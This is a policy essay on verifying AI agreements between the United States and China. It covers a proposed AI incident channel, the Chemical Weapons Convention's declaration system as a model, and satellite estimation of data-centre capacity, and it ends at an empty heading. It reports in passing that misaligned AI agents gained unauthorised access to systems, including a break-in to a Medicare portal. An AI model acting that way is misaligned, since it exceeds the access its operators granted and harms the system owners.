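The two leaders' unwritten understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions made with AI also dates from the Shenzhen meeting. China's summary of the meeting used a much broader phrase, calling for AI to be kept under human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, supports the understanding because, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. The two leaders have not said whether "involved" means that a person must choose each target or only approve a machine's list. The understanding would not have applied to an incident like the Medicare break-in, which involved no military decision.

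### What would count as an incident

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the United States and China have neither shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice nor a common understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes' summary of the article, he cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication but fears that either side could misread a technical event as an attack.

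The specialists who have suggested criteria disagree on the threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice, but Chan's probably would not. Bessent's original test, a threat to national security, would leave room for argument.

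A low threshold for notification could produce a lot of messages. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving misaligned agents. If each government sent a notice whenever an agent got into a system it should not have, officials might start to treat the channel the way Services Australia treated its public inbox. With a high threshold, officials would take each alert seriously but would have to find the smaller break-ins themselves, without an explanation from the other government.

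Two levels of notice might avoid this. The technical staff Triolo suggests, who could work through existing AI safety institutions, could exchange routine notices. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. She also distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, but a government may not know at first which it is facing. Requiring it to decide before sending an alert would cause the same kind of delay as OpenAI's month of checking.

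Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports his argument that the mechanism can start without strategic trust, as long as both countries acknowledge that they are vulnerable. Agreed contacts and a way of classifying incidents would help each side clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. But earlier lines of communication have worked poorly. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

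### What a government channel needs from companies

Lim and Kok say another gap in the plan is that it leaves out the private sector. They quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks the mechanism is an achievable confidence-building measure but doubts that it will reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage. Triolo argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

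If the Medicare portal had been a Chinese health ministry's website, Washington could not have used the channel to warn Beijing for the first 54 days, because even OpenAI had not noticed the break-in. For the next 29 days, Washington could have sent a warning only if OpenAI had told it. The channel might also have done harm. If Beijing had discovered the intruder in July and asked about it, American officials might truthfully have answered that they knew of no such operation. OpenAI's admission in September would then have made that answer look like a lie and given Beijing less reason to trust later answers.

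A government channel still has some uses without company reports. Each government can ask the other about an intrusion it has found, and the answer comes from officials who can speak for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. The governments can also report accidents with military systems, which may never involve a developer.

OpenAI could tell Services Australia which flaw the agent had used and what it had done on the server, details that American diplomats could not have provided by themselves. But a company cannot confirm that American intelligence agencies were not involved, so a rival government would still need an answer from Washington before it could rule out an attack.

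The Australian case also turned out fairly well for reasons that would not apply between rivals. Albanese could speak to Altman directly, and parliament could question one of his senior executives. OpenAI wants to keep the trust of Australian customers and officials, but it does not offer its products in mainland China. If its agent used a software flaw to break into a Chinese government server, the company might also hesitate to tell Beijing about the flaw without first consulting Washington, where some officials might prefer to keep it secret so that American spies could use it.

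A Chinese developer would have even more reason to hesitate. China's Counter-Espionage Law could make it risky to send documents about such an incident to a foreign government. American agencies might also doubt that the developer had acted alone, because they suspect that Beijing knew about distillation.

Reporting to the home state first would solve some of these problems, because the government could send a notice and confirm at the same time that its own agencies were not involved. But this adds another step at which someone can delay or soften the message. The company would have to detect the incident and report it, its government would have to pass the report on, and the right foreign official would have to receive it in time and believe it. If each of these five steps succeeded independently with probability 0.8, the whole chain would work 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. Raising the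 company's two steps to 0.95 through better monitoring and a legal duty to report would increase this to about 46%.

Companies will also want to know how much of their reports their government will share with a rival government. A full account of an incident could reveal how a model was trained or what it can attack. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that whether it lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

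## Chemical industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but also to make mustard gas. The treaty's members therefore collect information from private companies about what their chemical plants make, and share it with one another through declarations. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check these declarations. Several proposals for international agreements on AI draw on this system.

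### How company data become a state's declaration

Article VI of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* lets states make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes if they declare the relevant plants and admit inspectors. Each state must make the treaty's bans part of its criminal law and set up a national authority, a government office that collects declarations from companies and submits them to the OPCW.

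Britain's national authority, part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, deals with about 350 organisations a year. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must by law give the government the information it asks for and let inspectors in. They enter their figures in a secure online database, and the authority sends the national declaration to the OPCW. In 2025 it did so 13 days before the deadline, on March 18.

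The British government is answerable for the figures once it submits them. If a company hid a production line, the British declaration would be wrong, and other members could ask the government to explain. A foreign government reading an AI company's pledge has to guess how far the company represents its home state, whereas chemical companies' data is declared by the state itself. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero describes the checking of declarations as a confidence-building measure.

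### Schedules and thresholds

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, and no state may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because owners might be able to convert these plants to make weapons.

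| Category | Yearly amount a state must declare | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection | Minimum notice | Usual maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Over 100 g at most research and medical sites | Any declared facility | Depends on the facility | Depends on the facility |
| Schedule 2 | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
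| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other plants | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

States declare each year's activities within 90 days after the year ends. They also declare what they expect plants to do with scheduled chemicals in the coming year, at least 90 days before it begins for Schedule 1 and 60 days before for Schedules 2 and 3. If a company later plans extra work with a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, the state must declare it at least five days before the work starts.

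### A plant that makes 15 tonnes a year

Suppose a company plans to make 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2027. Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the treaty's rules for Schedule 2, confirms that a state must declare a plant making more than 1 tonne a year of a part B chemical, and that the OPCW can inspect one making more than 10 tonnes. The company's government must therefore declare this plant, and the OPCW can inspect it. (Part A chemicals have lower thresholds, so 15 tonnes of any of them would also be enough for both.)

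The government has to declare the planned production by early November 2026 and the actual production by the end of March 2028. The declarations list the plant's owner, address and capacity, the quantity made and its purpose, and any countries that receive the chemical. The OPCW must first inspect the plant within a year of the first declaration of production. Its inspectors compare the company's records with the declaration and take samples to look for undeclared listed chemicals. They also check that the company has not made any Schedule 1 chemical or diverted its thiodiglycol to a forbidden use.

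If the company cut production to 5 tonnes, the government would still have to declare the plant, and the plant would remain open to routine inspection for three more years. The rule covers the previous three years, so a company cannot avoid routine inspection by cutting production for one year. The declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 are a tenth of the inspection thresholds (UK government, 2025). The OPCW therefore knows about many plants that it does not routinely inspect but that could quickly expand past the inspection threshold.

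### How thorough the checks are

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to its annual report, OPCW (2025). Eleven were at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 plants, 10 at Schedule 3 plants and 137 at other chemical plants.

The treaty limits yearly inspections of a country's Schedule 3 and other chemical plants to a combined total of three plus 5% of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. In 2024, 70 British organisations declared activities in these two categories. If each had one site, the limit was 6.5, and Britain received six inspections. India had 642 declarations in the same categories in 2023, according to its National Authority CWC. If each covered one site, the formula would give 35 inspections, so the limit of 20 applies. An average Indian plant would then be inspected at most about once every 32 years, and one that broke the rules for five years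 would have only about a 15% chance of being inspected in that time. The OPCW gives riskier plants more weight when choosing which to inspect, so the odds for a suspicious plant should be higher.

States also often submit their declarations late. By the end of 2024, 88 states had declared relevant plants or activities for 2023, but only 68 of them had met the deadline, according to a separate OPCW (2025) report.

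Routine inspections are much better at finding errors in a declaration than at finding a plant that a state has left out. Syria joined the Convention in 2013. The OPCW has been trying since 2014 to establish whether Syria's declarations of its chemical weapons programme were complete, and had not done so when the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

A member that suspects a secret site in another member's territory can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection, and the inspected state may learn the location only 12 hours before the team reaches the country. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies with lessons for AI, says the power to hold these inspections has been crucial to the treaty's effectiveness. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, or states may have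 found the accusation too provocative to make. The Syrian case suggests that deterrence was incomplete at best.

### Comparing exporters' and importers' figures

The OPCW can also check declarations of trade against each other, because two governments report the same shipment. Suppose one state declares that it exported 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol to another, which declares imports of only 8 tonnes. The 4-tonne difference exceeds the 1-tonne threshold, so the OPCW counts it as a transfer discrepancy and asks both governments to explain it.

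States' declarations of most large transfers do not match. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports that states declared 1,603 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2019. Of the 817 above the thresholds, 581 (71%) showed discrepancies, involving 92 states. The rates in earlier years were similar.

Many of these mismatches probably have innocent causes. According to the WTO, states did not agree on what "import" and "export" meant until 2008, when they settled on the physical movement of chemicals between territories. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists differences in national thresholds among the possible explanations. India, for instance, ignores mixtures that contain less than 30% of a part B chemical, so its figures may differ from those of a country that counts weaker mixtures.

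Because so many mismatches have innocent causes, a mismatch is weak evidence of diversion. Suppose 1% of transfers are diverted to a forbidden use and always produce a mismatch, while 70% of honest transfers also produce one. A mismatch then raises the probability of diversion only from 1% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.693), or about 1.4%. If better definitions reduced the share of honest transfers with mismatches to 5%, a mismatch would raise the probability to about 17%. An AI agreement that asked two countries to report the same chips would need common definitions from the start.

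### What other governments can see

A company that gives its production data to its own government may worry that they will reach a foreign competitor. Other members of the treaty can ask the OPCW for a list of the Schedule 2 plants that a state has declared. The list gives each plant's owner, address, main activities and listed chemicals, but the rules do not require the OPCW to include the plant's capacity or output. A rival government can therefore learn that a plant makes thiodiglycol without learning how much.

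The treaty's Confidentiality Annex also requires the OPCW to ask for no more information than it needs, and lets a state designate anything it submits as confidential. Staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it, and they must keep it secret even after they leave. During an inspection, the state can point out sensitive equipment or areas unrelated to the inspection, and sensitive photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. These protections also cover governments' own secrets. One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons has had its name withheld, so the annual report calls it only "a State Party".

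This arrangement gives foreign governments less detail than many AI system cards do, but more reason to believe what they receive. Much of the assurance comes from inspectors who examine the records and report whether those records match the declaration. This works only if the receiving government trusts the inspectors more than it trusts the company or the company's home state.

### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

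Companies helped shape these rules. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the main American trade body, advised negotiators during the 1980s, and in 1989 industry representatives from many countries met officials at a conference in Canberra. Governments also held trial inspections at working plants before the treaty was finished. Negotiators learned from these trials how much inspectors needed to see, and companies learned whether they could protect their trade secrets.

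The companies also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Three years after the treaty took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Before selling Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, members must get a certificate from that state saying what the chemicals are for and who will use them. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American industry warned that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the treaty days before it took effect. The treaty now has 193 members, so a company in a non-member state has almost nowhere to sell Schedule 2 chemicals abroad.

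Most chemical companies also gave up little by supporting the convention, because they did not make their money from nerve agents. They accepted paperwork and occasional inspections in return for a clearer separation between their industry and chemical weapons. Frontier AI developers are in a harder position because the models that most worry foreign governments are also their best products.

### An equivalent for AI

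The chemical system could be adapted to AI roughly as follows.

| Part of the system | Chemicals | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a state declares | Plants, quantities and planned production | Data centres, large training runs and planned runs |
| Declaration threshold | 1 tonne of a part B chemical | For example, 10²⁵ computing operations |
| Inspection threshold | 10 tonnes | For example, 10²⁶ operations |
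| Who collects the data | The national authority | For example, CAISI in the United States and CAICT in China |
| Who receives the declaration | The OPCW | A new international body, or the other government directly |
| What inspectors check | Production records and chemical samples | Chips, electricity use, training records and the model itself |
| Who can provide a cross-check | Exporting and importing states | Chip sellers and buyers, or cloud companies and the developers that rent from them |

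The example uses the thresholds from the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which happen to differ by a factor of ten, as the Schedule 2 thresholds do. If a developer used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, its government would have to declare the run and inspectors could check it, as with the 15-tonne plant.

Suppose each of the developer's chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed. In 100 days, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so the run would need about 43,000 chips. Inspectors could compare this figure with the number of chips in the data centre, its electricity bills and its training records. If they found 100,000 chips, they would ask what the other 57,000 had been used for.

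Most of the proposals adopt only parts of the chemical system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) focuses on rules for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because these rules look relatively practical to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows the distinction nuclear inspectors make between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that inspectors may need access to data centres and computer code. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends developing verification methods before governments urgently need them.

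*Governing dual-use technologies* also considers giving leading AI countries permanent seats or extra power in a new organisation. The Convention is a milder precedent. As a rule, 16 of the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, but each member has one vote. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a looser alternative, in which countries adopt common rules and review each other's compliance without a formal treaty. It is modelled on the body that sets international standards against money laundering.

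Part of the national system already exists for AI. California collects confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and CAICT has asked Chinese companies for details of their safety teams and tests. But neither has to share this information with a foreign government. An agreement modelled on the Convention would require them to, which would matter more to a rival than another public report.

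Advance notice might be the most useful part for AI. A yearly declaration of past activity would be far too slow, because a training run that began in January might not appear in one until the end of the following March. Under a version of the five-day rule, Beijing would have learned of the training run behind Claude Mythos Preview before it started, rather than learning about the model after Anthropic had begun using it. But the notice would have given only the size of the run, since nobody could have declared in advance how good the finished model would be at hacking.

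### Where the comparison breaks down

A tonne of thiodiglycol can be in only one place and can be used only once, whereas a company can copy a trained model in hours and keep using every copy. A state could declare that a developer had trained a model, but neither the state nor the inspectors could be sure how many copies existed, so a limit like the one-tonne ceiling for Schedule 1 chemicals would have little effect. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, even the developer's home state cannot list the users. This is a good reason to declare chips and data centres instead, much as states declare chemical plants as well as chemicals under the Convention.

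Inspectors, however, can learn much less about past use from a chip than from a chemical plant, because a chemical sample can show what the plant has been making, while a chip looks the same whichever job it has done. The developer in the example would probably answer that the other 57,000 chips had been serving customers, and inspectors would need detailed computer records to rule out a second training run. Those records may also contain the developer's most valuable secrets. Cryptographic proofs can in principle confirm a statement about a model without revealing the model, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that existing versions did not conceal a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

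Thresholds for AI would also go out of date much faster. The treaty's members first changed the schedules in 2020, 23 years after the treaty took effect, when they added new nerve agents to Schedule 1. If developers halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when governments signed an agreement would take about 3 × 10²⁴ five years later, below even the declaration threshold. An agreement that counted only the original training run could also have missed the change in Zhipu's GLM-5.3 that worried foreign governments most, because the model's gains in hacking came from further training of an older base model.

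The Convention partly addresses this because its ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose, whether or not it is on a schedule. Governments could likewise ban certain uses of AI in general terms and let a technical committee update the thresholds each year. The committee would still have to decide which models were dangerous. That would be harder than identifying a nerve agent from a sample, because testers who fail to find a dangerous capability in a model cannot be sure it is absent.

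The small number of frontier AI developers would reduce the inspection workload. The OPCW's Schedule 2 inspections took an average of 18 inspector-days each in 2024. At that rate, inspecting 20 AI developers twice a year would take 720 inspector-days, about a third of the inspector-days the OPCW spent on industry. AI inspections would probably take longer, but inspectors could realistically visit every important developer, whereas they can reach only a small share of Indian chemical plants.

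But secrets are harder to keep when there are so few companies. When hundreds of companies contribute to a national total, no company's figure can be worked out from it. If a country has two large developers, either can subtract its own computing from the total to get its rival's. Britain already has a version of this problem, since only one organisation declared Schedule 3 activities in 2024, so any national production figure would be that organisation's own. A handful of very rich companies can also put more pressure on a government than several hundred ordinary chemical plants can, especially if the government considers them essential to national security.

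The trade incentive would also be difficult to reproduce. Any state can escape the restrictions on non-members by joining the Convention, but China has no comparable way to escape American controls on chip exports. If Washington offered to relax some controls in return for verified declarations, China would have a much stronger reason to take part. American officials who believe that the controls preserve their country's lead would probably object.

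The biggest difference is that the Convention starts with a ban. Inspectors visit a thiodiglycol plant to check that it is not helping anyone make chemical weapons, which every member has agreed to give up. States have no comparable agreement on which AI models or uses are unacceptable. The closest the United States and China have come is two understandings about military decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi reached a broader, unwritten understanding on military decisions made with AI. Counting chips could not show whether either country was respecting these understandings. Without a ban, inspectors could confirm that a declaration was accurate, but not that the activity it described was harmless.

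Accurate declarations could still help two governments that overestimate each other's progress, and agreeing to exchange them should be easier than agreeing on a ban. But governments have little experience with anything similar. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts only two major agreements since the Second World War, outside nuclear arms control, that required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which has been abandoned. As Syria showed, governments can rely on a declaration only to the extent that they can find what it leaves out, so an AI agreement would need some way to detect undeclared data centres.

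## What commercial satellite images can confirm

Satellites are the obvious way to look for data centres that a state has not declared, because large ones are hard to conceal from above. Private firms sell satellite images, so a ministry can buy evidence that does not come from the observed state or its companies. Inspectors on the ground would learn much more, but they need the host state's permission.

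### Who takes the pictures and who reads them

The usefulness of a satellite picture depends on its resolution (the width of ground that one pixel covers) and on how often the satellite returns. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that Planet Labs, a Californian company, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, more often than any other commercial operator. Most of these daily pictures have a resolution of about 3 metres. Vantor, an American firm formerly called Maxar, and Europe's Airbus sell pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, often of places the customer chooses. The EU's Copernicus programme provides its pictures for free. Its Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres at best, while Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works at night and through cloud, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026).

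An image's resolution determines which questions an analyst can answer. A cooling fan 5.5 metres across is about half a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 picture, so nobody could count the fans on a roof. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, which also serves newspapers, insurers, commodity traders and researchers. Airbus charges a few hundred dollars for a single picture, so even a small foreign ministry can afford one. People skilled at interpreting the pictures are harder to find. Large states have their own analysts and secret satellites, but commercial pictures are still useful to them because they can publish one without revealing what their own satellites can see. Universities, think tanks and newspapers do much of the public analysis, and others can buy the same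 pictures to check it.

### The missile silos in China's desert

In 2021 outside analysts found three fields of apparent missile silos under construction in China. CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (2021) argued that such discoveries had ended government intelligence agencies' near-monopoly.

| Field | Who announced it | Date | What the pictures showed |
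|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen, Gansu | Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis | June 30 | 120 silos under construction |
| Hami, Xinjiang | Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen | July 26 | Shelters over 14 silos, cleared ground for 19 more, and a grid with room for about 110 |
| Hanggin Banner, Inner Mongolia | A US Air Force research institute | August 12 | At least 29 silos, 13 of them under shelters |

*Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) reports that Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found the first silo field in Planet's pictures. China had covered many of the silos with inflatable domes about 70 metres wide, according to Shephard Media's *What’s the reason behind China’s ICBM silo building spree?* The domes hid the construction work, but rows of identical domes are distinctive in a desert, and each dome would have been about 23 pixels wide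 in Planet's daily pictures.

The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* described visible work on only 33 silos at Hami. It estimated the total of about 110 from the outline of the site.

The images could not show how many missiles China would put in the silos. *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), a Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, noted that China had used decoy silos before. During the Cold War, the United States planned to move its missiles around a field of silos so that Soviet planners would never know which ones were full. China might also have meant the silos for the DF-41, which can carry several warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

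The three fields had room for about 259 silos. China would need 777 new warheads if every silo held a missile with three warheads, but only 26 if one silo in ten held a missile with a single warhead. The Federation of American Scientists then put China's arsenal at about 350 warheads, so the same images were consistent with the arsenal more than tripling or growing by about 7%.

China's motive was equally uncertain. The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) said the silos could be part of a vast nuclear expansion or a costly negotiating ploy, since China was building them where others would be sure to see them. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied that the silos were for missiles. Outside analysts had told other governments where China was building and roughly how much, but those governments still had to guess why.

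### What the home state can withhold

An imagery firm is independent of the state it photographs, but its home state can restrict the images it releases. American operators have needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration since 1992. According to CJR, these licences let the government order a firm to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used it. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. Rules issued in 2020 require any restriction to cover the "smallest area" and last "for the shortest period necessary".

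The US government can influence satellite imagery firms through its contracts, without a formal order. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher quoted in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026), says these firms are very sensitive to pressure from Washington because the US government is their main customer.

A government that relies on satellite images bought by another state can lose access to them for reasons unrelated to the images. Ukraine lost access to some American images in March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence sharing and military aid. Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency closed Ukraine's access to its main portal for commercial images the US government had bought. Maxar, which supplied images through the portal, told Arab News that each customer decides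 how to share its data. Several industry sources said that nobody had stopped their companies from photographing Ukraine, so Washington had cut off access only to the images it had bought. Ukrainian users were regaining access by March 12, a day after talks between the two governments, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025).

The restrictions during the 2026 war with Iran went much further. On March 6, about a week after the United States and Israel began their air campaign, Planet began delaying new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. It soon extended the delay to two weeks and added Iran and nearby allied bases. A spokesperson quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* said no government had required this: "It is Planet's decision".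 On April 4, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet would withhold the pictures indefinitely, this time at the US government's request. Vantor also restricted access, but said it was following its own policies.

The US government said it feared Iran would use the pictures to attack American forces. But the pictures had also embarrassed the government by helping news organisations show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on a school that killed 175 people. The Pentagon initially disputed this. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem but that he was not sure an indefinite one was justified.

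Reporters at the Washington Post used pictures that Iran had released of damage to American bases as a partial substitute. They had good reason to distrust the source, so they compared Iran's pictures with older ones from Planet and less detailed ones from Copernicus, and concluded that Iran's were genuine. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites. Outsiders could believe a hostile government's disclosure because they could check it against pictures that government did not control.

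In early July, Planet reopened access to about 250,000 pictures taken since March 9 (Кенер, 2026, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*). But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described restrictions across much of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially based. The House Intelligence Committee has also asked for a new plan to regulate imagery firms with government contracts.

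European pictures are also subject to such limits. The investigative group Bellingcat found that Copernicus had been publishing pictures of Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank about a day late since March. According to Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*, the European Commission confirmed on November 5 that it was restricting some pictures but did not say which areas were affected. In July the EU had announced a delay for pictures of the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request, then withdrew it two weeks later.

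The American government has much less control over Chinese firms, three of which it sanctioned in May for supplying imagery to Iran. In a crisis, it could ask American firms to withhold pictures of American sites, so a third government that wants to watch both American and Chinese data centres should buy from firms in several countries.

### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, uses satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat.

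An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The analyst multiplies this by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. This gives the site's IT power, the electricity available to its computing equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

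Epoch AI reports that, based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice its model's estimate. In practice, its estimates have fallen between 77% and 118% of figures from other evidence, and it expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The 77% to 118% range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same figures. An analyst can also mistake one type of equipment for another. When Epoch AI treated the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

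Permits and company statements help catch such mistakes. American data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the generators and include a site plan. For the Stargate site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Local governments elsewhere may not publish permits, so an estimate for a Chinese site usually has less evidence to support it.

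Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia had 170 MW of IT power by August 2026. Epoch AI judged that buildings were operating from water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and coloured smears on the fans, which appear when fans are turning because many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments. One building was not fully operating on March 5 but was by May 12, which leaves a 68-day gap in which the site's estimated computing capacity more than doubled. The chip count also relies on Chinese reports, including one that about 76% of the server space in the area was occupied. A foreign government that quoted the estimate as independent evidence would therefore be partly repeating Chinese sources.

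Other analysts may reach different results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its estimates to companies. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that SemiAnalysis ranked an Amazon site in Indiana fourth among the largest campuses, while Epoch AI expected that site to be the first to reach a gigawatt.

### From megawatts to a training run

Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 MW. A foreign government might want to know how large a model the site could train.

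Suppose the site contained only H100 chips, an older Nvidia model that Epoch AI uses as its unit of comparison. Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for a server with eight of them, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the figure to just over 1.4 kW. Dividing 946 MW by 1.4 kW gives about 680,000 chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the developer achieves 40% of that speed, the site performs about 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. That is 21 times California's threshold for regulating a developer, and Colossus 2 would pass the threshold in just over four days. (The 40% is realistic, since Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on H100s.)

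| Assumption | H100s or their equivalent | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 680,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| True power is 1.4 times lower | 480,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| True power is 1.4 times higher | 950,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| The developer achieves 25% of full speed | 680,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| The chips calculate with 8-bit numbers | 680,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit numbers, and chips as efficient as Horinger's | 450,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
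| 8-bit numbers, and chips as efficient as Omaha's in 2028 | 2.2 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

An H100 runs about twice as fast when it calculates with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use them. The last two rows use Epoch AI's figures for real sites. Horinger needs about 2.1 kW to match one H100, while Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that Google's site will need about 0.44 kW by late 2028.

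The type of chip can therefore change the answer almost fivefold, which is more than the likely error in the power estimate. Satellite images cannot show the chips, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from estimates of which chips the owner had bought by the time the building opened. A government trying to better estimate a rival's training capacity would often gain more from a reliable record of chip deliveries than from sharper images.

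### What happens inside

Even a perfect estimate of a data centre's capacity gives only an upper limit on what a developer could have trained there, because the cooling fans run whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. For example, satellite images of OpenAI's data centres could not have confirmed its pause in training in September 2026. Images are better at showing a pause in construction. Airbus images helped Epoch AI follow the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site, where work stopped in January 2025.

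A data center's customer is often unknown. Cloud companies rent computing power to developers under contracts they may keep secret. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. A military customer could also rent part of a commercial building without changing its appearance.

Commercial satellite images could support a company's statement that it has built a 900 MW data centre, but hardly any of the promises in its safety framework. They cannot show what safeguards a model has, who can use it or whether the developer would withhold it if tests went badly.

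### Hidden sites and easier targets

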